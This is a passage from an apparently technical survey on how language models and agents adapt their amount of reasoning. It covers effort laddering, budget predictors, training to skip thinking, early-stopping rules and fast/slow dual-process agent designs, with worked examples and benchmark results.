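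For comparison, the researchers calculated the results of an oracle that always picks the cheapest setting that succeeded. The oracle did better than self-routing, but it relies on results that no agent has beforehand, and its advantage is partly luck. The same is true of the best division of a shared budget described earlier.

Laddering uses the result of a first attempt instead of a prediction. The agent starts at the lowest setting with thinking and, if a check finds that it failed, starts again at the highest. Suppose a low-effort run costs *c*ₗ and succeeds with probability *p*, and a high-effort run costs *cₕ* on any task. The average cost is then

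*c*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*cₕ*

which is less than *cₕ* if *c*ₗ is less than *p* × *cₕ*. GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 76% of Terminal-Bench tasks at low effort, so laddering would save money if its low-effort runs cost less than 76% as much as its xhigh ones. The real saving may be smaller, because the tasks that need a second run tend to be harder and may cost more.

On Terminal-Bench, laddering raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, compared with always using xhigh. (Sol's figures leave out one of the 89 tasks.) Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3%, and its cost fell by 30.5%. All eight models solved more tasks, but four cost more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's cost rose by 88%. Laddering adds at most one max-effort run to each low-effort run, so this model's low-effort runs must have cost at least 88% as much as its max-effort ones. The median saving was 41.5% on GPQA,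 25.3% on AIME and 15.5% on SWE-Bench Pro without the published fixes.

The researchers calculated these results from runs they had already recorded. Laddering counts as a success if either run succeeded, so it can't solve fewer tasks than the highest setting alone. To separate the benefit of changing the setting from that of a second attempt, they used the DeepSWE runs to compare three ways of retrying. The table shows the success rate and average cost per task for three of the models:

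| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

Laddering was much better than trying twice at low effort. Trying twice at xhigh solved the most tasks, but for Sol it cost 59% more than laddering and solved another 3.1% of the tasks. Luna almost never succeeded at low effort, so for Luna laddering was little more than a single xhigh run.

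All these results assume a reliable check. The researchers used the benchmarks' own graders, which also decided the final scores, and many users have nothing comparable. If a check wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of failed first attempts, the success rate becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*q*

where *q* is the chance that the second run succeeds after the first has failed. Suppose *p* is 70% and *q* is 50%. A perfect check gives a success rate of 85%, but one that accepts 40% of failures gives 79%. If the high setting alone solves 80% of tasks, laddering with the weaker check does slightly worse.

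The second run also has to start from a clean state, which is easy with a copy of a software project but harder if the first run changed something outside the project, such as a shared calendar.

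## How a system decides whether to think and when to stop

Self-routing worked poorly in Sun and colleagues' tests, but controllers trained on a model's past results do better on single questions. These controllers can set the amount of computation before the model starts, choose whether it thinks at all, or stop it partway through.

### Setting the budget before the start

Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, trained a predictor to estimate how much each question would gain from more computation. In their main experiments, a model writes several answers to a question and the system keeps the best one, so the budget is the number of answers it writes. They sampled many answers to thousands of questions, measured how much each further answer helped, and trained the predictor to estimate these gains from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between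 its layers, as it reads the question. The predictor adds very little computation because the model has to read the question anyway.

The system then hands out samples one at a time, each to the question with the largest predicted gain. This is the shared-budget rule from above, applied to whole samples. Suppose that answers are either right or wrong and that a check can recognise a right one. If each sample has a chance *p* of being right, the *b*th sample adds

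*p*(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹

to the chance of solving the question. Here is how the rule would divide eight samples among four made-up questions:

| Chance per sample | Gain from each of the first four samples | Samples received | Chance of solving it | With two samples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01, 0.00 | 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06 | 3 | 88% | 75% |
| 20% | 0.20, 0.16, 0.13, 0.10 | 4 | 59% | 36% |
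| 0% | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The system would solve 2.37 questions on average, compared with 2.10 for an equal split.

On mathematics problems, at budgets averaging eight or more samples per question, Damani and colleagues matched the success rate of splitting samples equally among questions while using 25% to 50% fewer samples. On ordinary chat requests, they saved at most 10%. Like the laddering results, the mathematics result relies on checking samples against the correct answers, so a question counted as solved if any sample was right.

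Small prediction errors can waste a large budget. Suppose the predictor gives the impossible question in the table a 1% chance per sample. With a budget of eight samples, this error doesn't change the allocation. But after 22 samples, every other question would gain less than one percentage point from another try, so the next 11 samples would all go to the impossible question. Something similar happened with programming problems, half of which the model never solved. At high budgets, the method did worse than splitting the samples equally. Damani and colleagues avoided this by grouping questions with similar predictions and giving every question in a group the same budget.

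Zhai and colleagues instead penalise computation. For each training question, they find the number of samples that maximises accuracy minus *λ* times the computation used, and adjust *λ* until average computation fits the budget. They then train a classifier to predict that number from 16 features, such as the question's length and a measure of uncertainty from one short model call. With an average of at most two samples per question, DeepSeek-V3 reached 56.2% on MATH, compared with 51.7% when every question got two. The equal split is a weak baseline because the answer is chosen by vote, and a vote between two samples is no better than a single answer. With an average of three samples, the method scored 57.5%, compared with 53.4% when budgets were assigned at random.

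### Training a model to skip thinking

A model can also learn to decide for itself whether to think. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, first gave a reasoning model an empty reasoning trace, so that it had to answer directly. On the three easiest of five levels of MATH problems, it was about as accurate as when it thought. They then trained two small models to skip thinking as often as possible without becoming less accurate overall. Each response gets the score

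*A* = *δs* + *R* − *R*₀

where *s* is 1 if the response skips the trace and 0 otherwise, *R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *R*₀ is the original model's average accuracy on that question. *δ* is a bonus for skipping, set to 0.05 in the main experiments. If a model solves a question 90% of the time with thinking and 87% without, skipping scores higher. If it solves the question only 60% of the time without thinking, the bonus is too small to make up the difference.

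The score alone would not have taught the models to skip thinking. They initially thought on every question, so training would never have produced a response without a trace to reward. Throughout training, the researchers therefore forced half of the responses to begin with the marker that ends the trace and the other half to begin with an ordinary opening word such as "Alright". This gave the models examples with and without thinking.

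*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) describes the opposite problem, in which a model stopped thinking. The model starts each response with one of two special tokens, which commits it to either a short answer or a long trace. It was first fine-tuned on pairs of short and long responses so that it could write both. In reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for a correct short answer, 1 − *γ* for a correct long one, and −1 for any wrong answer. Under GRPO, a standard training method, the number of long responses fell below ten within 120 steps.

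GRPO averages its updates over all the tokens in a response, so the token that chooses the mode has a weight of about 1/500 in a response of 500 tokens but only about 1/5,000 in one of 5,000. The model therefore learned to choose short answers much faster than long ones. Fang and colleagues fixed this by giving the choice a weight of 1/1,000 regardless of the response's length. With a weight of 0.5, the model's choices changed too quickly, and the model began sending questions to the long mode before training had improved its short answers to them.

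Both teams started from the same model with 1.5 billion parameters, though they tested it under different length limits:

| Test | AdaptThink: thinking skipped | Accuracy | Average tokens | Thinkless: thinking skipped | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 87% | 79.0% to 83.1% | 978 to 480 | 87% | 83.5% to 84.2% | 1,919 to 624 |
| MATH-500 | 77% | 80.6% to 82.0% | 4,887 to 1,782 | 48% | 86.1% to 81.8% | 5,675 to 2,555 |
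| AIME 2024 | 40% | 29.4% to 31.0% | 12,073 to 6,679 | 0% | 28.0% to 27.3% | 18,063 to 7,099 |

Some of the savings come from shorter reasoning traces. The Thinkless model thought about every AIME question and still used 61% fewer tokens, because the training also shortened its traces. When Zhang and colleagues set the bonus to zero, their model thought about almost every AIME question, yet its accuracy there rose to 34.8% and its responses became 23% shorter, so further training on mathematics problems helped by itself.

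The rewards may explain why the two models behaved so differently on AIME. Suppose a model solves a question 4% of the time with thinking and never without. AdaptThink's bonus of 0.05 for skipping thinking makes skipping the better choice, even though the model will then always be wrong. Thinkless's reward favors a short answer only if its accuracy is more than 1 − *γ*/2 times that of a long one, so it favors thinking whenever only thinking can produce a right answer.

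A model that skips its trace may also start thinking in its answer, as the ThinkDial model did. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. Its accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, but its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and contained ten times as many words such as "wait". The researchers then took the small part of the trained model's activations that best separates thinking mode from non-thinking mode and reset it to the original model's values. This removed 75% of the improvement. Most of the gain therefore came from the model's existing ability to think, which had moved into the visible answer.

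Zhang and colleagues checked for this effect and found little of it. On questions where their larger model skipped thinking, the share of answers with such words rose from 0.9% to 4.2%. For the smaller model, it stayed at about 8%. The token counts in the table cover whole responses, so they would include any thinking that moved into the answer.

### Reading the need to think from activations or a first answer

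A separate controller can make the choice without retraining the model. In *Adaptive Thinking* (ICLR 2026), Li, Hou and colleagues start from the finding that a question needs more thinking when a model's separate attempts at it disagree. Running those attempts would use up the computation saved, so they trained a small adapter to predict how much the attempts would agree, using the model's last layer as it reads the question. The prediction then sets the thinking budget. Across models including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, this cut thinking tokens by 20% to 60% at the same accuracy, while adding less than 0.1% to the computation.

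He and Feng (2026), in *When to Think Deeply*, let the model answer first. A fast model writes a bare answer, about five tokens long. A controller then reads the question, the answer, and signals such as how probable the fast model found its own words. From these it estimates how much a slow reasoning model would improve the result (Δ*Q*) and how much that would cost (*C*), and calls the slow model if

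Δ*Q* − *λC* ≥ *τ*

where *λ* is the weight on cost and *τ* is a threshold chosen on separate questions. The left side is a learned estimate of the value of computation. An agent could use the same method on a proposed action, provided that nothing carries out the action before the controller decides.

On 5,000 mathematics questions, the controller called the slow model 410 times, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 48.9%. The slow model corrected 111 wrong answers, but the overall gain implies that it also changed about 60 right answers to wrong ones. The average output grew from five tokens to 519. Always giving the fast answer scored slightly higher than using the controller on the researchers' own measure, which subtracts a penalty for tokens.

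The experiment shows that choosing the right questions matters, but it gives less evidence about how much slow thinking can help. When He and Feng sent 410 random questions to the slow model, overall accuracy fell to 46.8%, so the slow model was about 14 percentage points less accurate than the fast one on those questions. A simple confidence rule, which picked the questions on which the fast model was least confident, raised accuracy to 48.2%, 0.7 points below the controller's.

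### Stopping when the answers agree

Once a model is thinking, a controller can check whether it has already settled on an answer. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, interrupted DeepSeek-R1 at intervals and made it answer. On one set of competition problems, it wrote a median of 2,700 tokens but could usually give the right answer after 830. They turned this into a stopping rule:

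1. Let the model write 64 thinking tokens.
2. Insert a phrase that makes it state a final answer. Record the answer, then delete the phrase and the answer from the trace.
3. If the answer contains a word such as "wait" or "hmm", leave it out of the comparison.
4. Calculate the share of the last *w* recorded answers that match the newest one.
5. If the share is at least *τ*, stop and return that answer. Otherwise go back to step 1, unless the token budget has run out.

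On three sets of mathematics problems, the rule saved 11% to 29% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. Fu and colleagues use a similar score when a model makes several separate attempts. If *n* attempts fall into groups of matching answers, and *f*ᵢ is the share of attempts in group *i*, the score is

1 + (Σᵢ *f*ᵢ log *f*ᵢ) / log *n*

The agreement score is 1 when all the attempts agree and 0 when they all differ. For eight attempts, a seven-to-one split scores 0.82 and an even split between two answers scores 0.67.

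Both versions measure agreement, but a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. For example, a controller might stop a model after three matching answers to the riddle "How many months have 28 days?" If the model considers only February and answers "one" at 64, 128 and 192 tokens, the controller stops it there. With more thinking, it might have changed its answer to 12 by 256 tokens, since every month has at least 28 days. Requiring four matching answers would then have avoided the mistake, but every question would take at least 256 tokens. When the rule compares several attempts instead, eight identical wrong answers still get a perfect agreement score.

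Stopping early lowers accuracy only when further thinking would have corrected more answers than it made wrong, which is also when reconsidering an answer helps. Fu and colleagues prove that stopping preserves accuracy if the model's answers eventually settle and the window is long enough to tell a lasting answer from a temporary one, but the second condition does not hold for the riddle.

### Forecasting the benefit of more thinking

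Confidence rules have a similar weakness. *Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepConf for early stopping, ending a trace when the model's confidence over the last 512 tokens fell below a threshold. This rule can cut off a trace that is going badly, but a model can also be unsure just before it finds the answer, or confident in a wrong one.

Re-FORC instead forecasts how accurate the model would be after more thinking. An adapter reads the activations from the question and the trace so far. It then estimates *ψ*(*t*), the chance of a right answer after *t* more tokens, for every multiple of 512 up to 8,192. To train it, the researchers cut recorded traces off at regular points and tested how often the model answered correctly from each one. If the best answer so far has a value of *r*, the controller continues when, for some *t*,

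*ψ*(*t*)(1 − *r*) − *λt* > 0

where *λ* is the price of a token, which the user can change without retraining anything. Suppose the current answer has a 70% chance of being right, 1,000 more tokens would raise that to 80%, and *λ* is 0.0001. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.14, so the model keeps thinking.

This calculation assumes that the next answer is independent of the old one and that the system can keep whichever is better. Those assumptions suit a fresh attempt whose answer can be checked. If the system instead replaces the old answer with the new one, the gain in the example is only 10 percentage points (80% minus 70%), and the cost of the tokens cancels it out.

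The method still worked well in tests on four sets of mathematics problems. With Qwen3-4B, it used 26% less computation than fixed cutoffs and 21% less than DeepConf, at the same accuracy. It can also give up on a question. When the researchers set a high penalty for computation, the models spent a smaller share of their tokens on the hardest problems, where more thinking was unlikely to help. Unlike a count of matching answers, a forecast can in principle distinguish a wrong answer that the model is about to correct from one it will keep. But the forecaster sometimes overestimated the chance of success and kept the model thinking when more thinking was unlikely to help. If it gave a wrong answer the same high probability as the model did, it would stop the model too soon.

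Some systems combine these ideas. In *You Only Think Once* (2026), small models that answer questions about images first write a few short answers, and a probe on their activations scores each one. If no answer gets enough support, the model thinks once, and the system abandons the trace partway through if it seems to be failing. With this method, a two-billion-parameter model reached 41.2% accuracy, 4.7 points more than with always thinking, using about as many tokens as a single trace.

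### Varying the computation inside the network

All these methods change how much text a model writes, but a network can also vary how much it computes for each token. In 2016, Alex Graves introduced Adaptive Computation Time for recurrent neural networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly. It let the network choose how many steps to run. Later researchers applied the idea to transformers by looping a block of layers and letting the network decide when to stop.

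It is hard to tell whether such networks spend more computation where it is needed, because nobody knows how difficult each word of ordinary text is. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, therefore built ANIRA, a looped transformer, and tested it on artificial tasks whose difficulty they could set. One version chooses the number of loops for each token before looping starts. The other decides after every loop. If *α*ⱼ is the chance of stopping after loop *j*, given that the token has got that far, the chance of having stopped by loop *d* is

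1 − (1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂)…(1 − *α*𝒹)

and the network stops at the first loop where this reaches 50%. With stopping chances of 20%, 30% and 40%, the totals are 20%, 44% and 66%, so the token leaves after the third loop. During training, the researchers penalised the expected number of loops but never told the network which inputs were hard.

The networks still learned to loop more on harder inputs. When they evaluated arithmetic expressions with up to 16 operations, they used more loops for expressions with more operations. They first learned to solve these problems with nearly the maximum number of loops, then gradually used fewer. The version that decided after each loop needed fewer loops for the same accuracy on this task. On a task about tracing connections in a graph, its choices followed the progress of the search, while the other version relied more on how many connections each point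 had.

The networks could loop more on hard inputs without having learned a general method. On sorting and other standard algorithms, their accuracy dropped sharply for input sizes missing from the training data, even sizes between those they had trained on. They often used more loops on larger inputs and still got them wrong.

On mathematics questions in ordinary language, the number of loops didn't follow difficulty at all. The researchers added both versions to a Llama model that normally runs eight loops, and made the questions harder by adding clauses:

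| Questions | Eight loops | Choice before looping | Choice after each loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.3% | 45.7%, 6.1 loops | 43.7%, 4.1 loops |
| One extra clause | 23.5% | 24.1%, 6.0 loops | 23.0%, 4.1 loops |
| Two extra clauses | 5.8% | 5.8%, 6.0 loops | 5.1%, 4.0 loops |

The model used a quarter to a half fewer loops and lost at most 2.6 points of accuracy, but it used no more loops on the hardest questions than on the easiest. The number of loops could still depend on the difficulty of individual tokens, since a harder question may need more tokens rather than more loops per token. The saving is partly theoretical because widely used software for running language models expects every token to pass through the same number of layers. Unlike a reasoning trace, the extra loops leave no text for an observer to read.

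## Agents with a fast part and a slow part

Most of the controllers described so far adjust how long a model works on a single question. An agent with a dual-process architecture instead has a fast part that reacts, a slow part that deliberates, and a rule for switching between them. Designers built such agents before reasoning models became popular. The designs differ in what each part does, what triggers a switch, and what information passes between the parts.

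### The idea from psychology

Dual-process theory divides human thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich are among its main proponents, and Daniel Kahneman popularized it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). *Dual-Process Theory of Thought and Inhibitory Control* describes some of the evidence, which comes from belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they believe its conclusion. For example, "all birds have wings, all crows have wings, so all crows are birds" sounds right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. According to the theory, System 1 accepts the conclusion because it is believable, and System 2 has to check the logic. Psychologists disagree about whether there are two systems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes an objection from Keren and Schul,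 who argue that speed, effort and consciousness don't always go together, since a process can be fast yet deliberate or slow yet automatic.

Earlier studies cited in *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) found that language models' direct answers contain some of the errors that psychologists attribute to System 1, and that extended reasoning largely avoids them. But *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) treats the split between fast and slow parts as a useful way to build agents, not as a claim that they think like people. An engineer can build both parts whether or not the brain has them, so the argument for these designs depends on how well they perform.

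### Early designs

SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", has a controller, called a metacognitive module, that monitors the system's problem-solving. In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) tested SOFAI on finding a route across a nine-by-nine grid with penalties for certain squares and moves. The fast solver uses records of past trips to propose the next move and reports a confidence level. The slow solver repeatedly compares the possible moves on several criteria before picking one.

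The module decides in two stages. It accepts the fast solver's move if the system has enough experience of that square, is doing about as well as usual, and has enough confidence in the move. Otherwise it considers the slow solver, which it calls if there is time and

(*R*ₛ − *R*𝒻) / (*T*ₛ/*T*) > *θ*

where *R*ₛ and *R*𝒻 are the rewards it expects from the slow and fast solvers, *T*ₛ is the time the slow one needs, *T* is the time left, and *θ* is a threshold. Suppose the slow solver needs two seconds and would improve the reward by 6. The left side is 30 with ten seconds left but only 12 with four seconds left, so with a threshold of 20 the system deliberates only in the first case. If it has rarely used the slow solver on a square, it chooses at random, which also gives it experience for later estimates.

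SOFAI earned more reward and took less time overall than either solver alone. It mostly used the slow solver at first and shifted to the fast one as its records grew. *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023) describes a similar two-stage module for planning problems.

SwiftSage replaces these estimates with simple rules. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SwiftSage*, built it for ScienceWorld, a text simulation with 30 types of task, such as boiling a liquid or testing whether a substance conducts electricity. Its fast part is a model with 770 million parameters that learned to imitate successful runs and writes one action at a time. The agent calls GPT-4 when any of these things happens:

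- Five steps in a row bring no increase in the score.
- The fast part proposes an action that is impossible in the current situation.
- The next action is critical, such as giving the final answer.
- A result is unexpected, such as a broken stove.

GPT-4 receives a summary of the history, plans what to do next, and turns the plan into a list of about five actions. The agent carries these out, then returns control to the fast part.

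SwiftSage scored 84.7 out of 100, while ReAct and Reflexion, two agents that call GPT-4 at every step, scored 36.4 and 45.3. SwiftSage also used only 757 GPT-4 tokens per action, compared with 1,971 for ReAct and 2,983 for Reflexion. But its fast part alone scored 49.2, more than either GPT-4 agent. The fast part had trained on many variations of the same tasks, while the GPT-4 agents saw only one or two examples, so part of SwiftSage's lead comes from training. The first rule also depends on a running score, which few real tasks provide.

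*Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes Talker-Reasoner, a design that divides the work by job instead of by difficulty. A fast Talker converses with the user, while a slower Reasoner plans, calls tools and updates the agent's state, the shared record of its beliefs. The paper's example is a sleep coach. The Talker can keep the conversation going without doing the planning itself, which reduces delays, but it may give advice based on beliefs that the Reasoner is about to revise.

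### A learned planner inside one model

Newer designs learn when to plan. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, put all the parts inside the reasoning trace of one language model, SR²AM. At each turn, a controller called the configurator decides whether to make a plan. If so, the planner writes down the current situation, a proposed action, the result it expects, and possibly further actions and results. The actor, which does the remaining reasoning, then calls a search engine, a web browser or Python, or gives the final answer. The chance of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

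*p*(*a* | *s*) = Σ *p*(*u* | *s*) *p*(*c* | *s*, *u*) *p*(*a* | *s*, *c*)

where *u* is the configurator's decision, *c* is the plan, and the sum covers all decisions and plans. Separating the three factors lets the researchers remove one and measure what changes.

The main version of SR²AM has 30 billion parameters. It first learned from 10,787 examples of DeepSeek-V3.2 solving problems with tools, in which another model had marked the steps that needed planning and written out the plans. It was then trained with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers.

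SR²AM averaged 71.3% across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, science, data tables and web research. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 685 billion parameters and the same tools, averaged 73.2%. MiroThinker, an agent about the same size as SR²AM that reasons without this structure, scored 74.2% but wrote 11,295 tokens per task, while SR²AM wrote 5,518.

These comparisons involve models with different training. To isolate the parts, Deng and colleagues removed them one at a time from the training examples and tested the models before reinforcement learning:

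| Training examples | Accuracy | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 66.6% | 4,925 |
| Without free-form reasoning | 46.8% | 1,188 |
| Without predicted results in the plans | 65.2% | 4,602 |
| Without the option to skip planning | 65.2% | 5,451 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2's original reasoning only | 65.3% | 3,844 |

Free-form reasoning was by far the most important part. The full design was only 1.3 percentage points more accurate than plain imitation of DeepSeek's reasoning, and it used 28% more tokens. Each score comes from 330 questions attempted three times, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

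The configurator also rarely skips planning. SR²AM planned on about 84% of turns before reinforcement learning and 86% afterwards. The share of turns on which it planned two or more steps ahead rose more, from 5% to 15%.

The structure may matter more during reinforcement learning. After 400 steps, an eight-billion-parameter version of SR²AM scored 56.2%, compared with 47.6% for the same base model reasoning freely, and used 34% fewer tokens. The freely reasoning model's traces grew until 22% of its runs overflowed the context window. However, only SR²AM had first learned from a stronger model's examples. When the researchers trained both kinds of model on examples based on o4-mini's work, the models given structured examples scored 1.2 to 3.5 points higher. That comparison isn't exact either, because GPT-4.1 filled in the reasoning for the unstructured examples afterwards.

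### Learning when to switch

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) tested the switch between the fast and slow parts more directly, using simpler agents that contain no language model. They kept both parts fixed and trained only the controller, so differences in results come from the switching.

The fast part is four small neural networks that learned to imitate a planner on half the tasks. The slow part is a search program that has an accurate model of the environment and can make short, medium or long plans. Each action takes one unit of time and planning *k* actions takes 0.5*k* units, so making and carrying out a ten-action plan takes 15 units. The controller's inputs are the four networks' uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, for each of its last four decisions. Reinforcement learning trains it to reach the goal quickly.

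The table shows the average time per task, so lower is better:

| Task | Learned switching | Always react | Best fixed plan length | Share of choices that were reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Moving a robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Solving a maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
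| Moving around obstacles | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

Switching did best on every task, but only narrowly on two of them. When the researchers hid the networks' uncertainty from the controller, the average time over the five tasks rose from 24.1 to 36.8. When they hid its earlier observations, it rose to 43.5. An agent with a fast part and a poor trigger can do worse than one with no fast part. On the box task, where a wrong push can make the goal unreachable, the time without the earlier observations was 110.7, more than twice the time taken when always making medium-length plans.

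The controller planned less when planning took more time, but the mix of short, medium and long plans barely changed. It had learned when to plan but not how far ahead. Adding a little randomness to the results of actions raised the reactive share from about 45% to 70%, mainly because long plans became less reliable.

In another test on three of the tasks, the fast part kept learning from the planner's actions. The controller gradually stopped calling the planner, much as SOFAI came to rely less on its slow solver. An agent that repeats similar tasks may therefore need its slow part mostly at first.

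### When the world changes during thinking

In Labiosa and Hanna's tests, planning takes time, but the environment doesn't change until planning is finished. In an environment that changes during planning, the delay can also make the answer wrong.

Suppose the calendar agent is booking a room while other people are booking too. It reads the list of free rooms once. After two seconds of thought it can choose an adequate room, worth 0.6, and after 20 seconds a better one, worth 0.9. If other people take each room at a constant rate of *h* per second, a room is still free after *t* seconds with probability exp(−*ht*). The quick choice is worth 0.6 exp(−2*h*) on average and the careful one 0.9 exp(−20*h*).

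An agent with two parts could also book the adequate room right away, keep thinking, and switch to the better room if it is still free. If the two rooms are taken independently, the average values are:

| Rate at which a room is taken | Quick choice | Careful choice | Quick choice, then switch if possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per second | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 3% per second | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
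| 10% per second | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The careful choice is better only when *h* is below about 2.3% per second, so that a room stays free for 44 seconds or more on average. At 3%, the agent still finds the better room, but too often someone else has taken it. Doing both is best in every row, before accounting for the extra thinking, but the agent must be able to cancel the first booking.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea with an agent called AgileThinker, which plays three games: crossing a road with moving cars, steering a snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. Each game moves on after a fixed number of tokens. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

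AgileThinker runs two models at once. DeepSeek-R1 plans from a snapshot of the game, and its reasoning may last several moves. Near the end of each move, DeepSeek-V3 reads the current state and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses an action. AgileThinker can therefore use unfinished reasoning, whereas SwiftSage waits for GPT-4's complete list of actions. V3's prompt includes a warning that the plan may be out of date and should be used as a reference, not an instruction.

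At medium difficulty, AgileThinker's average score fell from 0.90 to 0.58 as the time per move shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. R1 alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05. In one game, R1's snake crashed into a wall because the snake kept moving while R1 planned from its old position. V3 alone scored about 0.39 at every speed. It had enough time but planned poorly, and its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder.

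Running both parts wasn't always best. In the snake game, R1 alone scored 0.96 at the slowest speed, compared with 0.83 for AgileThinker. At the fastest speed, V3 alone scored 0.48, compared with 0.42 for AgileThinker.

Some of AgileThinker's advantage could come from the extra computation of running two models. To check, the researchers made the two models take turns within the same total number of tokens. AgileThinker still scored 0.72, 0.58 and 0.85 on the three games, better than either model alone. It also won when they measured real time instead of tokens, but each move in that test lasted six minutes because DeepSeek's service produced only about 21 tokens a second. The results are therefore better evidence about handling delay in slow games than in faster tasks such as driving a car.

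In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) used two models to play Doom, a much faster game. A small model chooses a command every half second, and the system calls a reasoning model, Qwen3.6, when the small model is unsure or the player seems stuck. The game continues while Qwen3.6 thinks. In the main versions of the system, Qwen3.6 was busy for 38% to 70% of the game, and by the time a plan took effect, the image it was based on was typically 9 to 29 seconds old. The agent did not reach the exit in any of the 33 games.

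Another way to deal with delay is to start thinking before all the information has arrived, for example while a user is still speaking. In a position paper, Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, calls the resulting trade-off the information–slack dilemma. Starting early leaves more time but may waste work on the wrong problem, while waiting gives the agent better information and less time to use it. Zhang proposes measuring

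E[*q* × 1(*L* ≤ *D*)]

where *q* is the quality of the answer, *L* is the delay after the input ends, and *D* is the delay allowed. The second factor is 1 if the answer is on time and 0 if it is late, so a perfect late answer counts for nothing.

In Zhang's made-up example, four blocks of text arrive at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, a question about them arrives at 4, and the answer is due at 4.5. Waiting for the question and then counting only what it asks about takes 1.25 seconds of work, so the answer comes late, at 5.25. Building a general index as the text arrives takes 3.25 seconds of work in total but delivers the answer at 4.25. Guessing the question in advance takes 1.75 seconds of work and delivers the answer at 4.5, but only if the guess is right. If 60% of guesses are right, guessing scores 0.6 and indexing scores 1. If only 2.75 seconds of processing are available, the full index can't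 be built and guessing is the best of the three.

### Two parts or a good trigger

A better result from a two-part agent doesn't show that it needed two parts. One example is SOFAI-LM, a later version of SOFAI built from language models (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*). A fast model proposes a solution, a program checks it, and the fast model tries again using feedback on its mistakes. A reasoning model takes over after a fixed number of failures, or if the fast model stops improving.

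The tasks were fixing bugs and colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. SOFAI-LM fixed 70% of the Python programs and 73% of the C++ ones, while the reasoning model alone fixed 37% and 40%. On graphs with 25 points, SOFAI-LM solved 42% of the problems and the reasoning model solved 2%. But the fast model with up to 15 rounds of feedback already beat the reasoning model on both kinds of task. The reasoning model had no checker and no second attempt, so the comparison mainly shows the value of checking.

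Passing the fast model's failed attempts to the reasoning model helped it fix bugs but made it worse at colouring graphs. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a buggy program needs only a local repair, whereas a wrong colouring may have to be redone from scratch.

Bailo's tests on recorded Doom situations more clearly separate the effect of the trigger from the effects of the fast and slow models. The fast models choose among commands in a single pass and give a probability for each option. Bailo gave Qwen3.6 the 30% of decisions in which a fast model was least confident, then compared the accuracy with that from handing over a random 30%. Accuracy means agreement with a rule-based player.

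One fast model, Laya, was right 56% of the time by itself, and Qwen3.6 was right 69% of the time. When Laya handed its least confident decisions to Qwen3.6, the pair was right 75% of the time, 15 percentage points more than with random handovers. Another fast model, Kev 9B, was right 60% of the time by itself, but handing over its least confident decisions worked no better than handing over random ones. A fast model whose low confidence identifies its likely mistakes can therefore be more useful than a slightly more accurate one.

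Laya's confidence was high in fights, which Laya handled well, and low near exits, which it did not handle well. Within one type of situation, though, confidence was no better than chance at picking out wrong answers. When Bailo chose the fast model and the handover rate on separate games, the gain over random handovers was still 13 points. The pair's small lead over Qwen3.6 alone may have been chance, so it is safer to conclude that a good trigger gave about the same accuracy with far fewer calls to the slow model. Changing the order of the options cut Laya's gain to seven points.

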